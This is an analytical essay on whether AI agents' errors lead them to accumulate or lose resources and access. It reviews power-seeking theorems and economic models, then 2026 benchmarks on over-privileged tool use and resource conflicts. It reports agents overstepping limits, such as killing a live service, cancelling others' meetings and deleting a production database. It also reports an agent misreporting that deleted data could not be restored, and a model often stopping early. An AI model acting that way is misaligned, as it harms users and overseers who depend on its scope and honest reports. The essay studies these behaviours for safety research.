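The best-known mathematical results on options and power concern agents that choose well. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an environment as a finite set of states with moves between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy chooses moves to collect the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The paper defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward that an optimal agent can collect from there on, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, while a state from which it can choose the better of two places to stay has a power of 2/3.

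Their theorem says that for most reward functions it is optimal to keep options open, where "most" is a count over the ways of assigning rewards to states. In a simplified game of Pac-Man, one action leads to being caught by a ghost and the other lets the player reach either a cherry or an apple. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways, and being caught is best in only two of them. In general, if the rewards of any reward function are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the action with more options as favour the other. The theorem requires that the branch with more options contain a copy of the smaller branch, once the states are relabelled, and that the agent can reach either branch only by choosing it at the fork.

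These conditions rule out many everyday mistakes. Turner and colleagues also prove that a patient agent has almost equal power in two states if it can move from either one to the other in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 1% per step, the difference is at most 0.01. So a permission that the agent can regain in one step adds almost nothing to its power, just as it is not worth keeping when it is easy to recover.

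The theorem is about policies that never make a mistake. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can reach five final states, two of which can each be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets 0.5 on average, however many options it has. An agent that knows how to reach three of the states gets 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five gets 0.83. An agent that acts at random may spend most of its time where it has many options, but it doesn't benefit from them. Its operators may still have reason to worry, since a random mistake can do more harm when the agent has more access.

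*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that are not optimal. In one example, an agent picks a final screen at random from those it could reach after 1,000 steps of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, then steers towards it. Far more of these screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so the agent nearly always leaves the room. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. In another example, the agent has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. Most reward functions over final outcomes favour climbing down, but an agent that picks its first move at random dies four times out of five.

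The theorems' implications for an error-prone agent depend on the kind of error. An agent that deletes a key by accident is acting at random, and the theorems give no reason to expect such slips to add up to more access. An agent that misreads its instructions and then competently carries out the wrong task is more like one pursuing a random goal. It will probably keep its access while doing so, because access helps with most tasks, including wrong ones.

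### Objections to the theorems

The philosopher David Thorstad has written two papers on why such theorems don't show that AI systems will seize power from people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they establish the wrong claim. An agent may find an action useful without taking it, just as most people would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank. Keeping options open is also a long way from disempowering humanity. He cites Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve options, but argues that disempowering people might close off options. The two sides therefore disagree much less about whether agents will keep their options open than about how far they will go to do so, and keeping a spare login doesn't require going far.

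Another objection is about counting states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would in fact enter it, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the dream states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

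The random walk has a similar weakness, because dividing one situation into many on paper would increase the share of time the agent appears to spend there. But an operator can check the number of situations against the agent's log and include only the moves between them that mistakes actually cause.

Thorstad also objects that reassigning rewards reveals little about any particular agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doubts he could easily have had the opposite preference. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although they will use their judgement. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. They also write that their results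 do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

This objection also applies to accidents, because a misread instruction usually resembles the correct one. For example, an agent that confuses two customers' folders needs about the same access as it would for the right task. A count over every possible reassignment of rewards is therefore a weak guide to the effects of its mistakes.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea with different mathematics. He imagines an agent with unknown goals that maximises its expected utility, where utility is a number for how much it values each outcome. One position gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every outcome available from the other position, and others too. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful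 position.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in six. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should choose the first position, where it can be certain of avoiding it. An agent that only wants to reach one outcome should choose the second, where its chance is a half instead of a third. He concludes that power-seeking is easiest to predict for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, and harder to predict in a world of many rivals, where gaining power requires sacrifices.

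Tarsney's agents make no mistakes either, choosing at random only between options they value equally. But his results help explain why an agent might keep the login. If it costs nothing to hold, keeping it leaves open everything the agent could do without it, so an agent with almost any goal has no reason to give it up. Once holding it costs even 1 per period, keeping it and giving it up each leave open some options that the other rules out. Whether the agent should keep the login then depends on how often it expects to need it and how much getting it back would cost.

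## When random errors lead to loss

An agent that makes mistaken gains and mistaken losses equally often can also end up with less than it started with. The drift formula makes three assumptions, each of which fails for some resources. It assumes that each mistake adds or removes a fixed amount, that an unneeded resource stays until somebody removes it, and that an agent is as likely to take something by accident as to destroy it.

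### Proportional mistakes

Suppose each mistake changes an agent's holdings by 10% instead of by one unit. A gain multiplies them by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9. The average of the two factors is 1, so the expected holdings never change. But a gain and a loss together leave only 99% of the holdings, so a typical agent, which has about as many of each, loses 1% for every two mistakes. After 1,000 mistakes, it has 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of what it started with.

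The gains of a few lucky agents offset the losses of the rest. After 1,000 mistakes, about 5% of agents have more than they started with. Fewer than one in a thousand hold half of the expected total, each with at least 150 times its starting amount. After 10,000 mistakes, there is only about a one in four chance that any agent in a fleet of a million is above its starting point. The expected holdings are still 100% of the start, but they depend on agents so rare that a real fleet would probably contain none.

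The economist Alexis Akira Toda derives a standard formula for the typical path. In Toda (2023), *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, the typical growth rate is

average return − ½ × variance

For mistakes of 10% in either direction, the average return is zero and the variance is 0.01, so typical holdings shrink by about 0.5% per mistake. With mistakes of 1%, they shrink by only about 5% over 1,000 mistakes.

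This downward pull can outweigh a small difference in how often gains and losses are reversed. If operators reverse 49% of gains and 51% of losses, lasting gains outnumber lasting losses by about 4%. With mistakes of 5% (e = 0.05), average holdings then grow to 2.7 times their starting level over 10,000 steps, but typical holdings fall to 22% of it. With mistakes of 10%, lasting gains must outnumber lasting losses by about 10.5% to stop typical holdings from shrinking. A large difference overcomes the pull, and proportional mistakes then speed up accumulation. If operators reverse a fifth of gains and nine-tenths of losses, there are eight lasting gains for every lasting loss, and typical holdings grow about 27-fold in only 1,000 steps.

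The pull toward loss also depends on people not correcting the losses. Suppose operators top an agent up whenever it falls below its starting amount, and otherwise don't intervene. After 1,000 mistakes of 10% each, the typical agent has nearly doubled its holdings, and the average holding is more than six times the starting amount.

Whether the size of a mistake is proportional to the amount an agent holds depends on the resource. Permissions mostly come and go one at a time. Mistakes with stored data are more likely to be proportional, because an agent with more data has larger folders to copy or delete by accident.

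### The dispute over ergodicity

The physicist Ole Peters studies the gap between average and typical outcomes in economics. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he considers a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% per toss, so average wealth after 100 tosses is about 130 times the starting amount. But each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player, with 50 of each, has about 0.5% of the starting amount left.

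Peters calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value, and argues that economists wrongly treat wealth as ergodic. In his account, an expected value describes many players who pool and share their winnings, which a single player can't do. A fleet of agents could do this. If 100 agents made independent mistakes of 10% and their operators split the total equally after each round, every agent would have about 95% of its starting amount after 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.7% for a typical agent on its own.

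Economists have replied sharply to Peters. In *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) defend using expected utility to model risky choices, and say that it assumes nothing about how wealth develops over time. Toda complains that Peters's approach has produced few testable predictions. These replies concern how people choose between risks, but an agent that deletes a folder by accident isn't making a choice. They don't affect the arithmetic of the typical path, which is also part of Toda's own formula.

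One of the critics' examples does affect how an operator should use that arithmetic. Doctor and colleagues compare two processes that each run for three rounds. The first is certain to cut wealth to a thousandth in each round. In each round, the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out almost everything and otherwise multiplies wealth by ten. That loss is so extreme that the second process has the lower average growth rate, yet it has a more than 99.9% chance of turning $10,000 into $10 million.

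An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of deleting all its resources is in a similar position. It will almost certainly lose everything if it runs long enough, but about 99% of such agents finish a 100-step project without that happening. They still have what they accumulated, so the growth rate over the life of the project is the one that matters to an operator.

### Fair exchanges in a closed system

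Resources can also move between agents without the total changing. In *Distributions of money in model markets of economy* (2002), the physicist Anirban Chakraborti simulated such a market, which others later named the yard-sale model. He gave 1,000 agents a total of 1,000 units of money. In each trade, two agents chosen at random each put in as much as the poorer one owned and then split the pot at random. Neither had an advantage. After 15 million trades, more than 99% of the agents had nothing, and the rest had all the money.

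Mistakes alone can produce the same result. In *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, Börgers and Greengard (2023) describe the transfers as errors, such as overpayments and underpayments. Each error transfers an amount equal to a random fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, in a direction set by a fair coin flip. Every agent's expected wealth stays constant, yet one agent eventually owns everything. Each agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its initial share of the total wealth.

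The poorer agent in each pair makes errors proportional to its wealth. If the stake is 10% of its wealth, each exchange multiplies that wealth by 1.1 or 0.9, so its wealth typically shrinks over repeated exchanges. The richer agent wins or loses the same amount, but that amount is a smaller share of what it owns.

Börgers and Greengard's proof tracks the sum of the squares of all the agents' shares, which is small when wealth is spread out and equals 1 when one agent has everything. Suppose two agents have 60% and 40% of the total, and 4% of the total is at stake. The sum is 0.52. It becomes 0.5392 if the richer agent wins and 0.5072 if the poorer one does, an average of 0.5232. Each exchange raises the sum on average by twice the square of the stake. Since the sum can't exceed 1, the stakes must eventually shrink towards zero, and that can happen only if all but one of the agents have almost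 nothing. Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq (2014), in *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model*, had proved a similar result for a very large population, in which the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, never falls and ends at its maximum.

The result depends on the poorer agent's wealth setting the stake. If the payer's wealth sets it, the distribution stabilizes because rich agents have far more to lose in an exchange, as *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) lists other ways to prevent concentration, including odds that favour the poorer agent and redistribution from rich to poor. A tiny wealth tax, shared out equally, is enough to stop one agent from getting everything, but it may not do much more. A tax of 1% per step guarantees each agent only 1% of an equal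 share.

In a fleet of 1,000 agents that start with equal shares of a fixed computing budget, the model gives each agent a 99.9% chance of losing nearly all its share. The fleet's total doesn't grow, which contradicts any claim that random errors must increase it. The result for the largest holder is more worrying, because that agent ends up with a thousand times its original share although nobody, including the agent, intended it.

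The model applies only to resources that one agent must lose for another to gain, such as hours on a shared cluster. It doesn't apply to permissions, because granting one to an agent takes nothing from another. It also isn't obvious that mistakes between agents scale with what the poorer one has.

### Money pumps

An agent can also lose resources because its preferences are inconsistent. A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent accepts every offer and ends up paying for what it had at the start. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with a professor who pays a dean $20 for each of three contract changes, ends up with the original contract, and is $60 poorer.

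Suppose an agent chooses between cloud plans A, B and C by comparing them two at a time and taking whichever is better on two out of three criteria. A is the fastest, second on price and last on storage. B is second on speed, the most expensive, and first on storage. C is the slowest, the cheapest, and second on storage. The argument then needs five premises:

1. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
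2. If it prefers one plan to another, it will pay some small fee to switch.
3. It judges each offer by itself, without considering later ones.
4. Its preferences stay the same throughout.
5. Somebody offers it C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, then A in exchange for B plus a fee.

The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with plan A again, having paid the fee when it could have kept A for free. The agent can lose this way even if no one is trying to exploit it. If a provider charges 1 unit per switch and advertises one of the other two plans at random each week, half the offers will appeal to the agent, and it will lose half a unit a week on average.

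Gustafsson acknowledges that this version fails against an agent that knows all three offers in advance. Such an agent can see that it would accept the last offer, so taking B would lead back to A minus the fee, which it likes less than C. It therefore moves to C, stops there and pays nothing.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The agent has A and can pay the fee at once to keep it, which ends the trading. If it refuses, it can swap A for B. If it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would accept C at the end, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer it would then be choosing between B and C, so it would take B. Its first choice is therefore between paying to keep A and ending up with B. If the fee is small enough, it pays, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

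One objection is that the agent could resolve to refuse everything and stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to act against one's preference at the moment of choice. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, that suggests the original ones were at fault. He also argues that an agent that dislikes being pumped for its own sake is in effect caring about a sunk cost.

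These replies are about rationality, but an operator mostly cares about what the agent loses. A simple filter could block any payment for something the agent already has or has given up. In both versions above, the agent would then finish with B and pay nothing. Its preferences would still be circular, and Gustafsson might call it irrational.

The same gap appears in arguments about AI. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility will follow strategies worse than others available to it. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorems exist. If so, inconsistent preferences don't guarantee that an agent will lose resources, but they expose it to losses when somebody charges it for switching and neither the agent nor its operators notice the pattern.

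The agent in a money pump makes the same choices every time, so a money pump also isn't a model of random error. A random version would be an agent that chooses each week between two equally good plans, as if by coin toss. It changes plan half the time and loses as much in fees as the agent with circular preferences. These fees steadily reduce its money but don't remove any unneeded permissions.

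### Upkeep

Neglect tends to cause loss rather than gain for resources that disappear unless somebody looks after them. Providers switch off rented servers when the bill goes unpaid, certificates expire, and colleagues claim idle machines.

Suppose an agent should hold 100 items. Each week it acquires 2 items it does not need and deletes 2 it does need. Every item it holds has a 5% chance of lapsing each week. Without lapses, the number of unneeded items would grow by 2 a week without limit. With lapses, it levels off at 2/0.05 = 40. Regular reviews produce the same kind of plateau.

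Needed items lapse too, so the result depends on how quickly people restore them. If each missing item takes T weeks on average to restore, the number missing, M, settles when 0.05 × (100 − M) + 2 = M/T.

| Average time to restore a needed item | Needed items missing | Unneeded items held | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 13 | 40 | +27 |
| 8 weeks | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 weeks | 70 | 40 | −30 |
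| Never | 100 | 40 | −60 |

Upkeep therefore limits accumulation even when people repair losses quickly, and turns it into loss when they repair them slowly. The agent in the bottom row has lost everything it needs but still has 40 items it shouldn't have. Its losses don't make up for that surplus if the operator is worried about misuse.

Upkeep can also turn a gain directly into a loss. If an agent has 50 units a week to spare and each unneeded server costs 5, it can afford ten of them. An eleventh takes it over budget, and if the provider responds by suspending the account, the servers the agent needs stop as well.

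With automatic renewal, the servers stay until the money runs out or somebody cancels them.

### Taking is harder than breaking

The most intuitive reason to expect loss is that building something takes several correct steps, while breaking it takes one. For example, a key that opens another system may be a string of 40 random characters. Changing any one of them makes the key useless, but typing 40 characters at random has practically no chance of producing a working key, so random actions almost never gain resources of this kind.

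Random errors don't lead to loss for every resource. Each permission is either granted or not, so an agent that holds few of them will nearly always gain one by changing one at random. Accidental deletion may also be harder than it looks, since a system may ask for confirmation first. An agent can also request administrator rights instead of read-only access by getting a single word wrong.

When gaining takes several steps, the balance depends on the agent's skill. Suppose an agent starts towards a mistaken gain on 5% of steps and makes a mistaken loss on another 5%. The losses always succeed, but each gain requires five further actions. If the agent gets each action right with chance p, only a share p⁵ of the attempted gains succeed. If operators undo 20% of the gains and 90% of the losses, a gain is eight times as likely to last as a loss, so the agent breaks even when p⁵ = 1/8, or p is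 about 0.66.

An agent that gets each action right half the time succeeds in only 3% of its mistaken attempts to gain resources, and loses about 4 units per 1,000 steps. One that is right 95% of the time succeeds in 77% of such attempts and gains about 26 units per 1,000 steps. Clumsiness is therefore a strong reason to expect losses from weak agents, but a weaker one as agents improve. It also applies less to misread instructions than to slips, since an agent can carry out the wrong task competently.

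Losses may be larger than gains as well as easier. A single command can delete a whole folder, whereas permissions tend to arrive one by one. If the average mistaken loss removed eight units and the average gain added one, the larger losses would offset gains being eight times as likely to last, even for an agent with perfect skill. Frequent backups would reduce this effect because people would undo a larger share of losses.

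### The assumption each model denies

The case for accumulation combines several assumptions, and each of these models rejects a different one.

| Model | Assumption it denies |
|---|---|
| Proportional mistakes | A mistake is the same size however much the agent holds |
| Yard-sale exchanges | Gains can come from outside the fleet, so the total can grow |
| Money pumps | The agent's deliberate choices do not drain its resources |
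| Upkeep | A gain that nobody notices stays in place |
| Taking is harder than breaking | Mistaken gains are as frequent and as large as mistaken losses |

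## Whether AI agents' errors are symmetric

If breaking things is easier than acquiring them, agents should lose resources by mistake more often than they gain them. Most published measurements seem to suggest the opposite. In 2026, several research groups found that agents often use more access than their tasks need, but few of their tests gave an agent the chance to give up too much.

### What a fair test would count

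An agent can go wrong with a login in four ways, depending on whether it already has the login and whether it should.

| | It should have the login | It should not have the login |
|---|---|---|
| **It has the login** | Giving it up is a mistaken loss | Keeping it is a mistaken gain |
| **It lacks the login** | Failing to get it leaves the agent short | Taking it is a mistaken gain |

A fair test would count all four errors in the same agents, on the same tasks and in the same units, and divide each count by the number of chances the agent had to make that error. Suppose an agent takes 5 of the 500 unneeded logins it could have taken, and drops 1 of the 10 it needed to keep. It has made five times as many mistaken gains as losses, but it errs on 1% of its chances to gain and 10% of its chances to lose. The raw counts determine whether its holdings grow, but an operator needs the rates to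 see which error the agent is more prone to make and to predict what it would do in a different job.

No published study seems to do all of this. Most count only how often agents take or use things they shouldn't.

### Unneeded and missing tool calls

In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting errors in both directions. They gave seven models 720 requests, such as "check my balance", in eight areas that involve private data, with six tools available in each. Human annotators had marked the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request. On average, the models called about 0.7 unneeded tools per request. The ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

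Zhang and colleagues also measured what share of the needed tools each model called. DeepSeek-v3, which overshot least, also missed the most needed tools. GLM-5.2 missed the fewest and was among the worst for overshooting. The models seem to trade one error for the other, as people do when they differ in how sure they need to be before acting.

These counts are hard to compare because there are more chances to make an unneeded call than to miss a needed one. Many of the requests need only one of the six tools, which leaves five tools that could be called unnecessarily and one that could be missed. If every request were like that, 0.7 unneeded calls per request would be an error on 14% of chances. A model that also missed the needed tool 14% of the time would have the same error rate in both directions, but would still make five unneeded calls for every missing one.

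To explain the overshooting, Zhang and colleagues suggest that missing a needed tool is worse for the agent than calling an unneeded one. If it is r times as bad, the agent does best to call a tool whenever the chance that the task needs it is above

1 / (1 + r)

With r = 4, the agent calls any tool that has more than a 20% chance of being needed. Suppose ten tools each have a 30% chance, and the agent knows this exactly. It calls all ten, of which seven are unneeded on average, and never misses one it needs. All its errors are therefore unneeded calls, even though its estimates are accurate. The agent with the spare database login kept it by the same reasoning.

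Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and don't claim to have verified it, but two of their results fit it. Models almost never overshot on precise requests, but called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary on vague ones, where more tools might seem relevant. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, made little difference, though it should have changed any overshooting that came from random sampling.

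An unneeded call reads data that the agent had no reason to see, but it leaves the agent's access unchanged unless the agent saves the data, so it is still not quite a mistaken gain. The standard is also strict, because it counts a call as needed only if it serves what the user literally asked for. Some users may welcome the extra information, though human raters judged most of the extra calls unwanted or neutral.

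### Choosing a needlessly powerful tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. In each, an agent has a task and six tools, three with modest privileges and three with sweeping ones, such as an administrator's override. Two AI judges and then human experts checked that each tool could do the job alone, so an agent never needs a powerful one. The first call to each modest tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools work on the first call. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three modest ones.

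Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The temporary errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably reduce the over-privileged rate. Yang and colleagues successfully trained agents to refuse harmful requests, but the rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. Training aimed specifically at using lower-privilege tools brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27%.

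None of these rates shows a lean towards gain, because ToolPrivBench never counts choosing a modest tool as a mistake. An agent that took too much and gave up too much equally often would get the same score as one that took too much just as often but never gave up too much. An agent that picked a tool at random each turn, and stopped once a call succeeded, would score 83%, which is worse than any of the eleven models. Compared with that agent, the models lean away from power, although less so after something fails.

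The agents also have all six tools from the start, so using a powerful one doesn't expand their access. Permission pop-ups on phones are closer to a real gain in access, because the permissions an agent grants can outlast the task. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes agents that systematically allow too much in ordinary pop-ups, with large differences between models. It too covers only the permissions that agents grant.

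### Labelling each tool with its power

In October 2026 a second team reran the 544 scenarios on eight models. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, compared five conditions:

- a plain prompt
- an instruction to use the least privilege necessary
- a label on each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10
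- the instruction and the labels together
- a label with the tool's typical response time, as a control

The privilege labels lowered the over-privileged rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, from 38.4% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5-397B. The response-time labels didn't significantly lower it for any model and raised it by 12.1 points for DeepSeek-v3.2, so the label's content matters. But much of the improvement was only delay. Qwen3.5-397B more often tried all three modest tools once before using a powerful one, which the benchmark doesn't count as over-privileged, although any of the modest tools would have worked on a second try. Such cases rose by 15.1 points. Combining the labels with the instruction worked better, raising the share of scenarios that the model finished without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

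Parkinson and colleagues also ran three small models without the temporary errors. Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate fell from 56.6% to 8.1%, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 63.4% to 6.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at 12.9%, less than a quarter of what Yang and colleagues had measured for it on the same scenarios. A model's measured rate evidently depends a good deal on how it is run.

This experiment is more informative about the direction of errors than the original because it also records when an agent stops before finishing a task that a second try would have completed. With the plain prompt, the eight models split as follows.

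| Model | Used a powerful tool | Finished without one | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 87.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 6.4% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 50.9% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 69.1% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 11.9% | 80.1% |

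The models err in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each modest tool once and then reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful ones, while Kimi K2.5 nearly always found a way to finish. Whether AI agents lean one way may therefore depend on the model. Stopping to report a fault can also be right, and Llama's unfinished runs came partly from calling tools that didn't exist.

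The cautious models in a fleet don't balance out the others. An agent that stops too early keeps the access it already had, so its caution doesn't offset what another agent gains. Holdings fall only when an agent gives something up, and agents have no opportunity to do that in these scenarios.

### Taking what another task is using

Agents that share a machine can also take resources from each other. In *CLASHBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) built 268 cases in which an agent's new task needs something that a running task already holds, such as graphics memory, a file lock or a meeting room. They tested 17 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, in 30 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other task failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max.

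In one run GPT-5.5 shut down a live AI service to free a graphics processor for a training job, and in another Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book its room. The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they interfered with the other task anyway, so inattention doesn't explain most of these takeovers. Adding a sentence that asked them to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of successful takeovers by only about 6 percentage points.

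When Xie and colleagues ran the same model on the same case through two programs, Claude Code and OpenCode, the decision whether to interfere differed 17.9% of the time. Yet the two programs' average interference rates were only 1.5 percentage points apart, and both were above half. An agent's choices can therefore look close to random from case to case even when they lean heavily one way overall.

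CLASHBench can't show whether errors are symmetric either, because the agent always starts without the resource. It never tests an agent that rightly holds something another task needs, so nobody knows how often the same agents would wrongly give way. Xie and colleagues call it a stress test, not an estimate of how often such conflicts end badly in practice.

The experiment shows that a single act can be both a gain and a loss. If one company runs both tasks, moving graphics memory from one to the other leaves the company's total unchanged, as in the yard-sale model. Deleting somebody's files to free disk space lowers the total. Some agents deleted a lock file that another process was using, or another task's installed program, and described this as clearing the way to try again.

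### Mistaken deletions

Agents have also deleted things outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he could. In the drift formula, this was a large mistaken loss that was quickly reversed.

Cases like this show that mistaken losses happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because nobody publishes the sessions in which an agent deleted nothing. They probably also make losses look more common than gains, because owners write about a missing database that stops their product within minutes but have no reason to post about an unneeded permission.

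Experiments that record everything an agent does beyond its task would be a better source. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures such out-of-scope actions on harmless requests, including a request to tidy up. An agent that oversteps may well destroy something when tidying up and acquire something when installing software. Both count as out of scope, so the total doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Sorting the actions by whether they added or removed a resource would come much closer to showing whether the errors are symmetric.

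### What users complain about

The only large dataset that counts some errors along with their opposites comes from complaints on Reddit. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts for failures of agents working on somebody's behalf, and found 6,623. Two pairs of the failure categories are near-opposites.

| Too much | Reports | Too little | Reports |
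|---|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 1,017 | Stopping before the task was done | 301 |
| Taking a serious step without asking | 276 | Asking when it should have gone ahead | 81 |

Both ratios are about 3.4 to 1, but they may exaggerate how much agents lean towards doing too much, because people post about what annoys them. In a survey of 73 experienced users by the same team, participants rated stopping early and asking too often as less serious than most other failures, so users may complain about them less. Mittal and colleagues warn against reading the counts as frequencies. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had practically no correlation with how many survey participants had experienced it.

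Even if the ratios were right, they wouldn't compare gains with losses. An agent that runs all night uses computing power it didn't need, but its operator has less money afterwards and the agent has gained nothing. A serious step without permission might be an unauthorised purchase or a deleted folder.

Running too long can also be a larger error than stopping early. An agent with an hour's work can't stop more than an hour too soon, but it can run on for days. Agents could therefore run too long on average even if both errors were equally frequent.

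### Designing a paired test

A paired test has to establish what each task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) offers a method for the permissions that coding agents request. It runs a task with all the requested permissions, then again with one removed and the instructions unchanged. If the result still works, the task didn't need that permission.

Some tasks have more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds this for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, compared with 3.2% for Google's equivalent. A tester could count a permission as needed if it appears in all of these sets and as unneeded if it appears in none, and ignore the rest.

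The test would use matched pairs of tasks. In the first task, the agent lacks a login it doesn't need and can get it with a single command. In the second, it has the same login, needs it for a later step, and can delete it with a single command. The tester would count how often the agent takes the login in the first task and deletes it in the second. In further pairs, the agent would start one task with an unneeded login that it should return, and the other without a login that it needs and should request.

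Choosing which temptations to include in a test is harder. An agent is tempted to seek more access when a tool fails, and to delete things when a disk is full or it is asked to tidy up. A tester who included many failing tools and no full disks would find that agents lean towards gain, while one who did the reverse might well find that they lean towards loss. It is probably safest to sample situations from logs of real work, where they occur in realistic proportions. The tester could also use the logs to count the chances of each kind per thousand steps, which is needed to convert rates per chance into the rates per step in the drift formula.

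The test would have to be fairly large. It takes about 100 errors to distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one with reasonable confidence, and if agents err 1% of the time, getting that many errors takes about 10,000 chances to err. These should come from many different tasks, because agents tend to repeat their mistakes, and running one task a hundred times might yield a hundred copies of one error.

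### Combining biased errors with unequal reversal

Biased errors come from the agent and unequal reversal from the people and software around it, so the two contribute separately to growth. If ē is the average of e_G and e_L, the chances per step of a mistaken gain and a mistaken loss, and r̄ is the average of the two reversal chances, the drift splits exactly into two parts:

drift = (e_G − e_L)(1 − r̄) + ē(r_L − r_G)

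The first part is zero when the errors are symmetric, and the second is zero when people undo gains and losses equally often. The table applies this to an agent that makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 steps.

| Gains and losses per 1,000 steps | Chance of undoing a gain, a loss | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.2, 0.9 | +35 |
| 75 and 25 | 0.55, 0.55 | +22.5 |
| 75 and 25 | 0.2, 0.9 | +57.5 |
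| 25 and 75 | 0.2, 0.9 | +12.5 |

In the third row, the two causes add up. In the last row, an agent that makes three times as many mistaken losses as gains still accumulates resources, because its operators repair most of the losses. So even a clear finding that agents make more mistaken losses than gains wouldn't rule out accumulation.

A single mistake can also contribute to both parts. An agent that grants itself standing access when it needed access for only an hour has taken too much and has also made the excess less likely to disappear. In 91 of the ToolPrivBench scenarios, the needlessly powerful option makes a permanent change where a temporary one would do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, two of the most careful models, had their highest rates in this category, at 6.6% and 16.5%.

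*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes showing an agent the cost of each permission, including those it holds but doesn't use, and granting extra access through leases that expire automatically. Showing the costs should mainly reduce mistaken gains, while the leases should mainly undo them. Asking people to approve each request would probably do less, since, according to the paper, one vendor's users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission prompts.

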